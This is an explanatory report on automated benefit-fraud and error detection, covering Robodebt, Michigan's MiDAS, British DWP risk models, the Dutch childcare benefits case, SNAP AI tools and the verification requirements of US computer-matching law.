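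On 25 November 2019, shortly before Amato's hearing, the government accepted that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). The Federal Court made orders two days later with both sides' consent, attaching reasons from a joint letter by the parties. Nothing before the decision-maker suggested that Amato had earned her wages in equal amounts, and her declarations indicated that she had not. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*.

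The law still allows averaging in some cases. In June 2021 the court declared debts invalid where officials had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income. If a payroll record shows a fixed salary throughout the year, dividing the annual total by 26 is a reasonable way to work out one fortnight's pay.

In 2018 the department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that averages were the best available evidence and that it used them only when claimants had not taken the opportunity to supply better information. This defence has some merit, because an agency can't leave a case open every time someone ignores a letter, and claimants often know most about their own work.

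But Amato's silence told the department nothing about her wages in April 2012. It might have suggested that she had moved. The department also had better evidence within reach, since her employer still had the records and the law allowed officials to ask for them. Claimants, who had no such power, had to reconstruct earnings from as long as five years earlier, when nobody had told them to keep the payslips. A formal review rarely helped either. Only 1.1% of debts received a statutory internal review, Victoria Legal Aid reports, and many of the reviewing officers went on using the average. (The general rules on who must prove a debt are a separate subject.)

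### 433,000 people and two settlements

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021). That averages about $4,100 per person. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It took money from current benefits and tax refunds and used private debt collectors.

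These totals count debts without a legal basis, and some of the 433,000 people had probably still received too much benefit. The class action covered about 648,000 people, and about 202,000 of them did not qualify for money under the first settlement. Officials had assessed their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar records instead of averaged income, so the data matching did lead officers to genuine overpayments. Nobody can calculate the precision of Robodebt's flags from these figures, because the government withdrew the averaged debts without working out what each person really owed.

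A tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, but the department kept using it. The Royal Commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. The scheme ran for almost three more years. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department alleged that they had debts. Some of those deaths led to a review of the individual case, but neither department re-examined the method because of them.

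The class action began in November 2019 and settled a year later, on the day the trial was due to start. The government promised to cancel the averaged debts, refund what it had collected and pay a further $112 million, including legal costs. When the court approved the deal in June 2021, the judge called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". The judge saw little evidence that senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

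The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. Two members of the class applied in September 2024 to appeal against the old settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an action was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, before any court had decided that claim. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026, calling the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and saying the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 onwards, when the problems were well known.

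The new agreement is worth up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. It includes $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. People from whom the government recovered averaged debts can usually take a fixed $1,750 without proving further loss. Others can claim $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The agreement also covers some people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

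About 125,000 people registered, SBS reports. The litigation funder is to receive $35 million from the compensation money, and it has appealed over its payout, Caulfield (2026) reported in August in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. If the rest all went to registered claimants, they would receive an average of about $3,500 each, but any money left over returns to the government. As of October 2026, the administrators expected to make fixed payments by March 2027 and start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

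### MiDAS and the automated fraud finding

Michigan's unemployment agency had reasons to want better fraud detection. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years, according to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency responded with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

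From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS itself issued the fraud finding and set the penalty in many cases, instead of only flagging the claim for an officer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency put the total at roughly 50,000 fraud cases involving about 40,000 people. More than 20,000 of those cases were fully automated, and about 28,000 had "some level of staff involvement", according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Gilman's figure of more than 40,000 people accused with no human involvement therefore appears to combine the two groups.

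Michigan also averaged incomes, but over a quarter instead of a year. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for four weeks, loses the job and claims unemployment benefit for the other nine weeks. The employer correctly reports $5,200 for the quarter. Dividing that by 13 gives $400 a week, even for the nine weeks when the worker correctly reported no wages. If the agency then reclaimed $2,700 in benefits, a 400% penalty would add $10,800.

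The 93% figure for wrong fraud findings comes from the state's 2016 review, which Michigan Public's *State review* reported that December. Carr gives it as the error rate of the whole system, but the review covered only automated cases. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid.

The state's fund for unemployment penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The state was earning money from penalties and had little financial reason to look for mistakes in them, though this doesn't show that officials wanted false accusations.

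Carr reports that accused claimants had their wages garnished and their tax refunds seized, and that some lost their homes or went bankrupt. In January 2024, after more than eight years of litigation, Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement in *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The class contained about 3,000 people, less than a tenth of the number the agency had accused. The settlement averages about $6,700 per person before any legal fees are deducted, and it is separate from the refunds the state had already made.

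### What changed when staff took part

In early 2017 the agency began to review the roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May it had completed 14,454, upholding 7,582 fraud findings and reversing 6,872, or 47.5%. The reversal rate was about half that of the automated cases, but this does not necessarily mean that human involvement prevented half the errors.

The figures can't support that conclusion. The agency did not assign cases to staff or software at random. Staff may, for example, have received cases in which the claimant or employer had answered questions, and those would have had better evidence from the start. The reviews also took place in different years, perhaps under different standards, and the May figures cover only the cases the agency had reached by then. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a single click.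 The agency was also checking its own decisions, so some of the findings it upheld may have been wrong.

The agency attributed 72% of the reversals, about 4,950 cases, to its practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter to show that the claimant had worked while claiming benefit. Staff had taken part in all of those cases, and the average had still led to a fraud finding. That result doesn't depend on any comparison with the automated group.

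In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, it had received the relevant information after making its decision but did not consider it until the review.

A reversal in an averaging case did not always prove that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging for this purpose, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, and employers often did not. Some of these claimants may have worked in weeks when they said they had not, but the agency could no longer prove it and had not proved it when it imposed the penalty.

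In August 2017, the agency finished its full review of more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000, or 70%, and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. The state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before.

That total combines automated and staff-involved cases, but it allows a rough check on the May comparison. If the agency reversed 93% of the 22,000 automated cases it had already reviewed, it must have reversed about 59% of the remaining 40,000, well above the 47.5% in the May comparison. Either the agency reversed later staff-involved cases more often than earlier ones, or the larger total included more fully automated cases than the agency had originally counted. The difference between software alone and software with staff is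 therefore less certain than it appears from the two percentages.

### Three faults with different remedies

Averaging, the lack of an officer's check and unsupported findings about a claimant's conduct often occurred together, but they are separate faults.

| Cases | Did the agency treat an average as actual income? | Did an officer check the case? | What did the agency conclude about the claimant's conduct? |
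|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt as planned in 2015 | Yes, if the claimant did not supply acceptable information | Usually not | A failure to report income, often with a 10% penalty |
| Robodebt from February 2017 | Yes, if the claimant did not supply acceptable information | Yes, under instructions that favoured the average over unverified declarations | A failure to provide information, with a 10% penalty |
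| MiDAS, automated cases | In an unknown share | No | Fraud |
| MiDAS, cases with staff involvement | In 72% of the reversals reported by May 2017 | To some degree | Fraud |

An agency can correct the inference by asking employers for weekly or fortnightly wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a court agreement in which Michigan undertook to do this. Outsiders could also have found the fault quickly if they had seen the formula, because one claimant with irregular work is enough to show that it fails. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

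Another remedy is to put an officer in charge, but this works only if the officer can reject the averaged income. Officers handled Amato's case in 2018 and again in 2019. The second officer found a mistake in the dates but left the false income in place. In August 2015, Michigan stopped automated fraud findings and required trained staff to decide every case, contacting the claimant or employer when they needed more information. That contact matters more than the officer's presence because it can supply the weekly wages that the original match lacked.

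Neither remedy supplies evidence of intent. Even with accurate weekly wages and a careful officer, a real overpayment could still be an honest mistake.

Robodebt had a milder version of the same fault, because it treated arithmetical errors as evidence of misconduct. The law allowed the 10% penalty if a person had failed to provide required information, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. In the first version of the programme, Centrelink added the penalty to about 72% of debts, according to Victoria Legal Aid. The Royal Commission found that internal legal advice had apparently assumed that any debt produced by averaging meant the claimant had failed to report a change in income.

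Michigan went further and called the mismatches fraud. The state agency found no overpayment in about 340 cases, or 5% of the reversals it reported in May 2017.

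## What a risk score says about one claimant

Records from Amato's employer and bank showed that the department's averaged income figure was wrong. A risk score doesn't give a claimant anything that specific to respond to, because it comes from comparing the claim with other people's claims.

### How a model learns from other people's claims

A supervised model learns from old claims whose outcomes the agency already knows. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, adapted an openly published model for SNAP, following the usual steps. The training data are cases from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that state auditors drew at random and investigated in depth. Each case has features, such as household size, income, deductions, housing costs and the time since the last approval, and a label that records whether the benefit was wrong by more than the official tolerance.

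A program then looks for combinations of features that were common among the cases with errors. This one uses "gradient-boosted decision trees", which are many short sequences of yes-or-no questions about a household, each new one correcting prediction errors left by the earlier ones. When a new case arrives, the program runs its features through all the trees and produces a probability that the case contains an error, without identifying what the error is.

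Suppose Denise's claim gets a score of 0.82. If the model is well calibrated, about 82 of every 100 households with that score have a wrong payment, and Denise may be among the other 18. Suppose another baker enters the same wages, rent, family size and dates, but is hiding a second job. Both women get 0.82, because the model has the same numbers for both and no record of the second job.

A common measure of such models is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong case scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scoring would achieve 50%. In the states with high error rates, the SNAP model's median was 77%, which is good enough to help choose cases for review but far too low to decide them.

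An unsupervised anomaly detector uses no labels. It estimates what most claims look like and measures how far each one is from them. If rent takes up 40% of income for the average claimant, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a household that spends 80% is four standard deviations above the average. More elaborate detectors measure distance across many features at once. The output measures how unusual a claim is, not the probability that anything is wrong with it.

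If an agency investigates the 1% of claims that its detector ranks as most unusual, it will investigate 2,000 of 200,000 claimants even if every payment is correct. Ohio's recipient aged over 110 was very unusual but, according to the document the state produced, was alive. A careful fraudster, meanwhile, has good reason to submit a claim that looks ordinary.

### How a good model can be wrong more often than right

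Suppose an agency pays 200,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. Its model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 2% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,200 | 3,920 | 7,120 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 192,080 | 192,880 |
| Total | 4,000 | 196,000 | 200,000 |

Precision is 3,200 ÷ 7,120, or 45%, so more than half of the flagged people have a correct claim. The model rarely flags a correct claim, but there are 49 correct claims for every wrong one, so even a small percentage of them is a large number.

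Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting anybody:

precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ [(catch rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

= (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ [(0.80 × 0.02) + (0.02 × 0.98)] ≈ 45%.

The base rate of wrong claims affects precision as much as the software does. With the same model, precision falls to 17% in a group where 0.5% of claims are wrong and rises to 82% where 10% are wrong. An agency that buys a model tested on a caseload with many errors and runs it on one with few should expect many more false positives for each real error.

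The model is still useful because a flagged claim is about 22 times as likely to be wrong as one drawn at random, so an officer who starts with flagged claims will find far more errors in a day. The model classifies 97.6% of all claims correctly, and a supplier could advertise that figure as its accuracy, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 98%.

These figures are for wrong payments, and fraud is rarer. If a quarter of the wrong claims were fraudulent and the model caught them at the same rate as the others, only 800 of the 7,120 flagged people, or 11%, would have committed fraud. Gilman told States Newsroom that when fraud rates are low, programmers also have too few good examples to train on, which leads to more false flags and more missed fraud.

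### Learning from past investigations

The random audits behind the SNAP model are expensive, and many agencies have results only for the cases their officers chose to investigate. A model trained on those results can reproduce the officers' choices.

Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 10,000 claims, 5% of them wrong. Officers have checked 1,000 claims in the north and found 50 errors, and checked 100 in the south and found 5. If the agency labels every unchecked claim as correct, its training file shows an error rate of 0.5% in the north and 0.05% in the south. The model will score northern claims as ten times as risky. The agency then sends more officers north, where they find more errors, and the next training file shows a wider gap.

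Leaving out the unchecked claims would fix this example, because the rate among checked claims is 5% in both places. It would not help if northern officers had checked claims at random while southern officers had followed up only tip-offs, because the south would then look worse than it is.

The label may also be false, because it records an officer's decision to refuse a claim, and that decision is sometimes wrong. A training file built from Telangana's records could list Bismillah Bee's rejections as correctly detected ineligible claims.

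Random checks are the main remedy. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already makes some random checks to measure how much it overpays. For the year to March 2025, it drew about 12,900 claims at random and asked the claimants for evidence, according to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department instead trained its best-known risk model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals.

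### Housing benefit reviews in Britain

Every year DWP scores the more than two million people who receive housing benefit through local councils, and sends the councils the 400,000 highest-scoring cases for a full review. Runnymede Borough Council tells residents that the score predicts the probability of a change of circumstances. Such a change need not involve fraud. It could be a rent increase, which may mean that the council owes the tenant money.

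Officers get little help from the score. Rybaruk (2022), writing in the local government press, described scores that came with little data and usually without any clear feature of the claim to investigate.

In the pilot, about two-thirds of the high-risk cases had incorrect payments. In the first three years of real use, only 34% of reviews changed a payment, according to Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, which uses data the privacy campaign group obtained from the department. Almost 380,000 people whose payments were correct had gone through a review, some 200,000 more than the pilot implied. Those figures imply roughly 575,000 reviews in total, so councils reviewed only about half of the 1.2 million cases that three annual lists would contain.

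The fall from 68% to 34% may partly reflect a difference in definition. Big Brother Watch describes the pilot figure in one place as the share of claims with an overpayment, and in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) as the share with any wrong amount. Councils also review cases under pressure and may miss errors. A precision of 34% could still be much better than choosing tenants at random, but the published figures don't allow anyone to check this. Even so, the department used the pilot's figure to justify a national programme in which two out of three flags fell on people whose payments were right.

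### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment but can ask for an advance, which they repay later. Fraudsters exploited these advances when the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) put applications online. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

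In 2021 the department introduced a supervised model that gives each request a probability of being fraudulent. High-scoring requests go to an officer, who decides whether to pay. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred requests from different groups and how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that an officer refused the advance.

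| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model performed badly for people aged 55 to 65. It referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but officers then found much less to refuse. The referral rate for people aged 66 and over was 49 times as high, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The department accepted that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

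The nationality results are harder to interpret. Officers refused about the same share of referrals for UK and non-UK nationals, so a referral was equally reliable evidence for both groups. But for every thousand requests, non-UK nationals had at least 2.27 times as many referrals that ended in approval. Even when referrals are equally reliable for both groups, honest people in one group can be more likely to be referred.

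The higher referral rate could reflect more fraud in those requests, including identity fraud. It could also reflect officers who refuse foreigners more readily, since the officer's own decision determines whether a referral counts as correct. In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, said DWP had shown it data giving assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). A model can still produce such a gap if the features it does use are more common among foreign claimants.

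Earlier results differed. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In the 2024–25 figures, people who reported an illness were much less likely than others to be referred. The department could not test for race or sex because too few high-risk claimants had answered the equality questions.

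DWP calls the model about three times as effective as a random sample, but has not published its precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually wrong. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between £0 and £60 million, out of £800 million paid. The top of that range is 7.5% of the money paid. If the same share of requests were wrong, a model 2.9 times as effective as random selection would have a precision of roughly 22%. The real figure could be higher, because the estimate leaves out requests that officers had already refused.

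Trendall reports that over three years officers refused about 7,000 requests that the model had referred, which directly saved less than £5 million. The department credits its other controls with preventing far more fraud, and has not disclosed what the model cost.

### Selection for review and referral for fraud

A Targeted Case Review checks whether a Universal Credit award is correct. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów* reports that claimants have 14 days to supply evidence and may lose the benefit if they don't. According to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), a minister told MPs in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these cases.

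In November 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose cases, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports. Staff would still make every decision. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, puts the share of reviews that find a payment error at 21%. CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* reports that the department had expected about 30%. Both figures can serve as baselines for the new model, though neither measures its performance.

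Weeks earlier, on 22 October, the department had given an MP an answer that seems to suggest the opposite. The MP had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and how many of those referrals were upheld. The department gave no numbers and replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

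A review checks whether a payment is right, and the agency can open one without suspecting anybody. A fraud investigation tries to establish whether a person lied, and can end in a penalty or prosecution. A model that selects a claimant for review has not referred her for fraud, even if the officer who reads her bank statements later does.

Because of the word "directly", the answer would remain true even if a model chose every case for review and officers passed some of them to investigators. The answer also leaves out the advances model, because that model sends a request to an officer who decides on a payment. Yet the department's transparency record gives that model's output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. An MP would be wrong to conclude from the answer that models play no part in finding fraud.

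The two routes can feel similar to the claimant at first, because someone chosen for a review still has to find documents quickly to keep an income.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In the Netherlands, suspicion led to debts that ruined thousands of families. The tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the final amount later. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and keep proof of payment.

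From 2013 the administration used a risk classification model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, to select those that officers should examine by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The administration dropped the indicator in October 2018. The authority called its use unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 fined the administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. (SyRI, the fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020, was a separate one.)

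According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officers who received the selected applications did not learn why the score was high. They had to look for a problem without knowing what it might be. An officer in that position can ask for everything, and any gap in the paperwork may appear to confirm the score.

Suspicion also came from a separate anti-fraud team, which pursued childminding agencies it believed were helping parents to cheat, so not all the debts can be attributed to the model. In 2014 the administration stopped payments to families who used one agency in Eindhoven. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and found that officials had stopped the money before establishing whether each family was entitled to it. The administration had also asked parents for evidence without making clear what was missing. People rather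 than software had selected these families, but as with the model, families had to prove their innocence because they belonged to a suspect group.

As officials and courts then read the law, a small fault could cost parents their entire benefit. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If they could prove that they had paid only €1,500 of their share, the administration treated them as entitled to nothing and demanded back the whole €10,000 because €500 was missing. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed the administration to reclaim a proportionate amount instead.

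Officials also marked some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Those parents could not get an ordinary payment plan, so they had to repay the full debt faster than most could manage. Much like MiDAS's fraud finding, the mark attached a judgement about someone's state of mind to a problem with records.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax administration. The government resigned the following month. A better model would have spared some families the first examination, but it would not have changed what happened to a family with a missing receipt.

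### AI tools that read SNAP case files

Newer American tools are meant to give officers a specific reason to look, which the Dutch officers lacked. States Newsroom reports that Michigan's case reader uses Google's Vertex AI to go through a SNAP file line by line before the state pays. It might find that the wages on a payslip differ from those an officer typed in. That is closer to an inconsistency flag than a risk score, since the officer can resolve it by opening the payslip.

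Chohlas-Wood's study, published in November 2026, simulates how much such tools could save. It compares reviews guided by risk scores, reviews guided by AI flags, and a combination. The aim in each case is to bring a state's payment error rate below 6%, the level at which states must start sharing benefit costs. The simulation takes real errors from the fiscal 2024 audits and assumes how well software and staff would deal with them:

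| | Risk score | AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | One or more whole parts of the case, such as earned income | One specific discrepancy |
| Time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Errors it can lead to | Any, including undeclared income | Only those visible in the file, and 80% of these |
| False alarms | Depends on the model | 20% of flags |

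In the combined approach, reviewers check all the AI flags first, starting with the highest-risk cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below 6%, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. Where risk scores succeeded both alone and combined with flags, using them alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. California could reach the target quickly with AI flags, but Massachusetts could not reach it with flags alone because too many of its errors left no trace in the file.

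In one variation of the study, Chohlas-Wood gave the simulated agency a perfect ranking, which placed every case with an error ahead of every case without one. Even then, reviews without AI flags typically cost three times as much as the combined approach, since a reviewer who knew that a case contained an error still had to find it.

The result depends heavily on the study's assumptions, and the study tested no real AI tool. When ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%, the cost advantage fell from about seven times to 2.8. Changing which kinds of error AI can detect moved the number of jurisdictions where AI flags alone succeeded from 14 to 27. The study never separately varied the assumption that 80% of flags are right, which is the most important figure for claimants. If only 45% were right, as in the worked example above, reviewers would need about 14 minutes of checking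 per corrected error instead of 8. That might still be little work for the agency, but more than half of the flags would be false.

The starting data omit households that turned out to be ineligible, so the simulated error rates are generally lower than the official ones, which makes the target easier to reach. The cost estimates exclude building the software. Chohlas-Wood points out that the simulation does not measure delays, extra demands for documents or wrongful denials.

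Denise's undeclared warehouse job would have appeared in her file only if she had sent in a payslip from it. The wage match would have flagged her claim. The AI reader would probably have passed it, which would have been the right result in her case.

### When a score only orders the queue

Agencies usually defend risk scores by arguing that a score only helps officers choose whom to check first, and that the officer then decides on the evidence. Officers can't check everyone, and a tested model is a better way to choose than a hunch or alphabetical order. Before the advances model and its related controls, DWP made every Universal Credit claimant attend an appointment before paying an advance. A system that checks fewer people is a real benefit to most claimants.

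The defence holds when the same facts would lead to the same decision whatever the score. The advances model has some of the features this requires. Officers don't see a risk rating and aren't told that a model referred the case. They also receive randomly chosen low-risk requests, so they can't assume that every request they see is suspicious. When they approve a referred request, the typical delay is one day.

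A risk score can affect the outcome before any officer has considered the evidence. DWP used to pause flagged Universal Credit claims while it checked them, but stopped doing so routinely after complaints from claimants and politicians, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Under that policy, a high score could stop someone's income for weeks without any finding about the claim.

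A score can also change how much a person has to prove. Under risk-based verification, which a third of British councils once used, a low-scoring applicant might send copies of documents while a high-scoring one had to produce originals or accept a home visit. Big Brother Watch found that officers could raise a score in some circumstances but could not lower one that looked wrong. Closer checks also find more mistakes, so if two households have made the same small error and the officer examines only one closely, only that household gets a debt.

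Officials' language can turn an ordering into an accusation. Michigan's chief operating officer for health and human services told legislators that the AI case reader lets staff target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the state was using it to reduce payment errors. An officer who hears that may read the next file differently. (Experiments have tested how far officers defer to such cues.)

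A risk score has its most serious effect when a flagged claimant doesn't reply to a review letter. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells tenants that being selected for review doesn't mean they are under suspicion, but warns that the council will suspend their claim if they don't complete the review within a month. In the worked example, the model flagged 3,920 people with correct claims. If 5% of them failed to reply, 196 would lose a benefit they were entitled to, though no officer had found anything wrong. People with lower scores who were just as slow to answer letters would keep theirs.

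If the agency then records those 196 closures as errors found, the model's apparent precision rises from 45% to 48%, and the next version of the model will train on those records.

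## What independent verification requires of an officer

An officer has to know what counts as checking a flag, whether it comes from a data match or a risk model. American law gives the clearest answer. The *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* barred agencies from stopping, suspending, reducing or finally denying a federal benefit because of a computer match until "an officer or employee" had independently verified the information.

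Agencies had been matching records for more than a decade by then. In 1977 the federal welfare department compared the government's payroll with the welfare rolls to find federal employees receiving improper payments. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, traces the law to concern in Congress that people could lose their benefits without due process because of inaccurate data, and that nobody knew how much matching was going on.

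### Amount, access and period

Under the Act, independent verification means investigating and confirming the information behind the adverse action. Where they apply, the officer has to confirm:

- the amount of the asset or income;
- whether the person actually has or had access to it for their own use;
- the period when the person had it.

An officer can easily overlook whether a claimant has access to the money in an account. Suppose a claimant's name is on her mother's bank account so that she can pay her mother's bills. The bank's record has the right name, Social Security number and balance, but the money isn't hers to spend. The officer needs to confirm whether she can use the money for herself, as well as how much is in the account.

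The question of period would have settled Denise's case and stopped most of Australia's averaged debts.

Congress has put nearly the same wording in other laws. Section 1137 of the Social Security Act, in the Social Security Administration's *Income and Eligibility Verification System*, applies it to tax data that agencies use in SNAP, Medicaid, unemployment insurance and cash aid. The U.S. Code's *Use of income information from other agencies* applies it to veterans' benefits.

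### How Congress changed the duty in 1990

Two years later Congress rewrote the provision. The U.S. Code now forbids adverse action until "the agency has independently verified the information", and no longer mentions an officer or employee. Read alone, the new wording might let software verify the information by querying a second database.

The House committee that reported on the amendment, however, explained that the requirement existed so that computers would not affect people's rights without human involvement, and that nobody should lose a benefit over a "raw hit". Ortiz quotes the committee's view that there can be "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily correct". A committee report can guide a court, but it isn't law, so dropping the officer from the text did weaken the requirement.

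The amendment also created an exception. Every federal agency that takes part in a matching programme must have a Data Integrity Board of senior officials. The board can excuse the agency from independent verification if the information is limited to identification and the amount of benefits the source agency paid, and there is a "high degree of confidence" that it is accurate.

This makes sense for an agency's record of its own payments. If the Department of Veterans Affairs reports that it pays a man $900 a month, no better source exists for that amount. A wage report would not qualify, because wages are not benefits that the source agency paid. But the record can still be linked to the wrong man, which is one reason the agency has to notify him even when the exception applies.

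Congress asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to issue guidance on the new rules. In 1991 OMB published a proposal and asked what evidence could justify a high degree of confidence. It never published a final version.

### Social Security and SNAP rules

The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997) instructs staff who handle Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for elderly or disabled people with low incomes. Staff must verify all match data before any adverse action and should try to do so with the recipient. The exception covers payment data from the Department of Veterans Affairs and two other federal bodies that pay pensions. Unless those data need further work, the computer system posts them, writes the notice and adjusts the benefit. The law therefore allows a computer to cut a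 payment without an officer's check, but only on a narrow class of facts.

SNAP has a similar division. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Computer matching requirements* repeats the general ban on acting on an unverified federal match. More detailed rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) sort incoming information by how far a state may trust it:

| Information about a household | Status when it arrives | What the state has to do |
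|---|---|---|
| Social Security, SSI, cash aid or unemployment benefit, reported by the agency that runs the programme | Verified, unless the state has reason to doubt it | Notify the household and act |
| Wages from federal or state wage records | Unverified | Confirm amount, access and period, unless it already has information showing that this is unnecessary |
| Interest and other unearned income from tax records | Unverified | Confirm amount, access and period in every case |
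| A record that another state disqualified the person | Unverified | Obtain evidence for the disqualification, such as a court or hearing decision |

The rules are strictest for disqualification records. A state must complete verification before it sends a notice of adverse action, and a state that cannot support an entry it made must remove it from the national database. An officer who follows this rule obtains evidence of the decision behind the entry instead of just rechecking the entry.

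The rule for wages is weaker. A state can ask the employer, or it can write to the household, describe the information it received and ask for an answer within 10 days. If the household doesn't answer, the state must send a notice of adverse action. Denise's agency chose to write to the household. An agency can therefore move towards cutting a benefit when nobody has confirmed how much the wages were, whether the household had access to them, or during what period.

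When outside information contradicts a household, SNAP's rules require the state to give the household a reasonable chance to resolve the discrepancy before deciding. But the state may first try to verify the information directly, and contact the household only if that fails. Medicaid's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations direct the agency to ask the applicant for more information when data are not "reasonably compatible" with what the applicant declared.

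States can check unemployment claims against the National Directory of New Hires, a federal file of hirings and quarterly wages. They must first enter a data-sharing agreement, in which they accept that the directory is "not conclusive evidence" of anyone's address or employment and agree to verify its information independently.

### Matches outside the Act

The 1988 Act exempts an agency that compares two of its own files, unless it intends to act against federal employees. The Social Security Administration therefore tells staff that the verification rule does not apply when they match SSI records with the agency's own earnings file. The wages in that file could be as wrong or outdated as those in anyone else's, so the exemption has little to do with how reliable the data are.

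Denise's match falls outside the Act for a different reason. The Act applies only when at least one of the files belongs to a federal agency, and her state compared its own SNAP roll with its own wage reports. Her protection comes from the SNAP rule that treats state wage data as unverified. The Act also wouldn't cover a risk model that a state runs only on its own case files.

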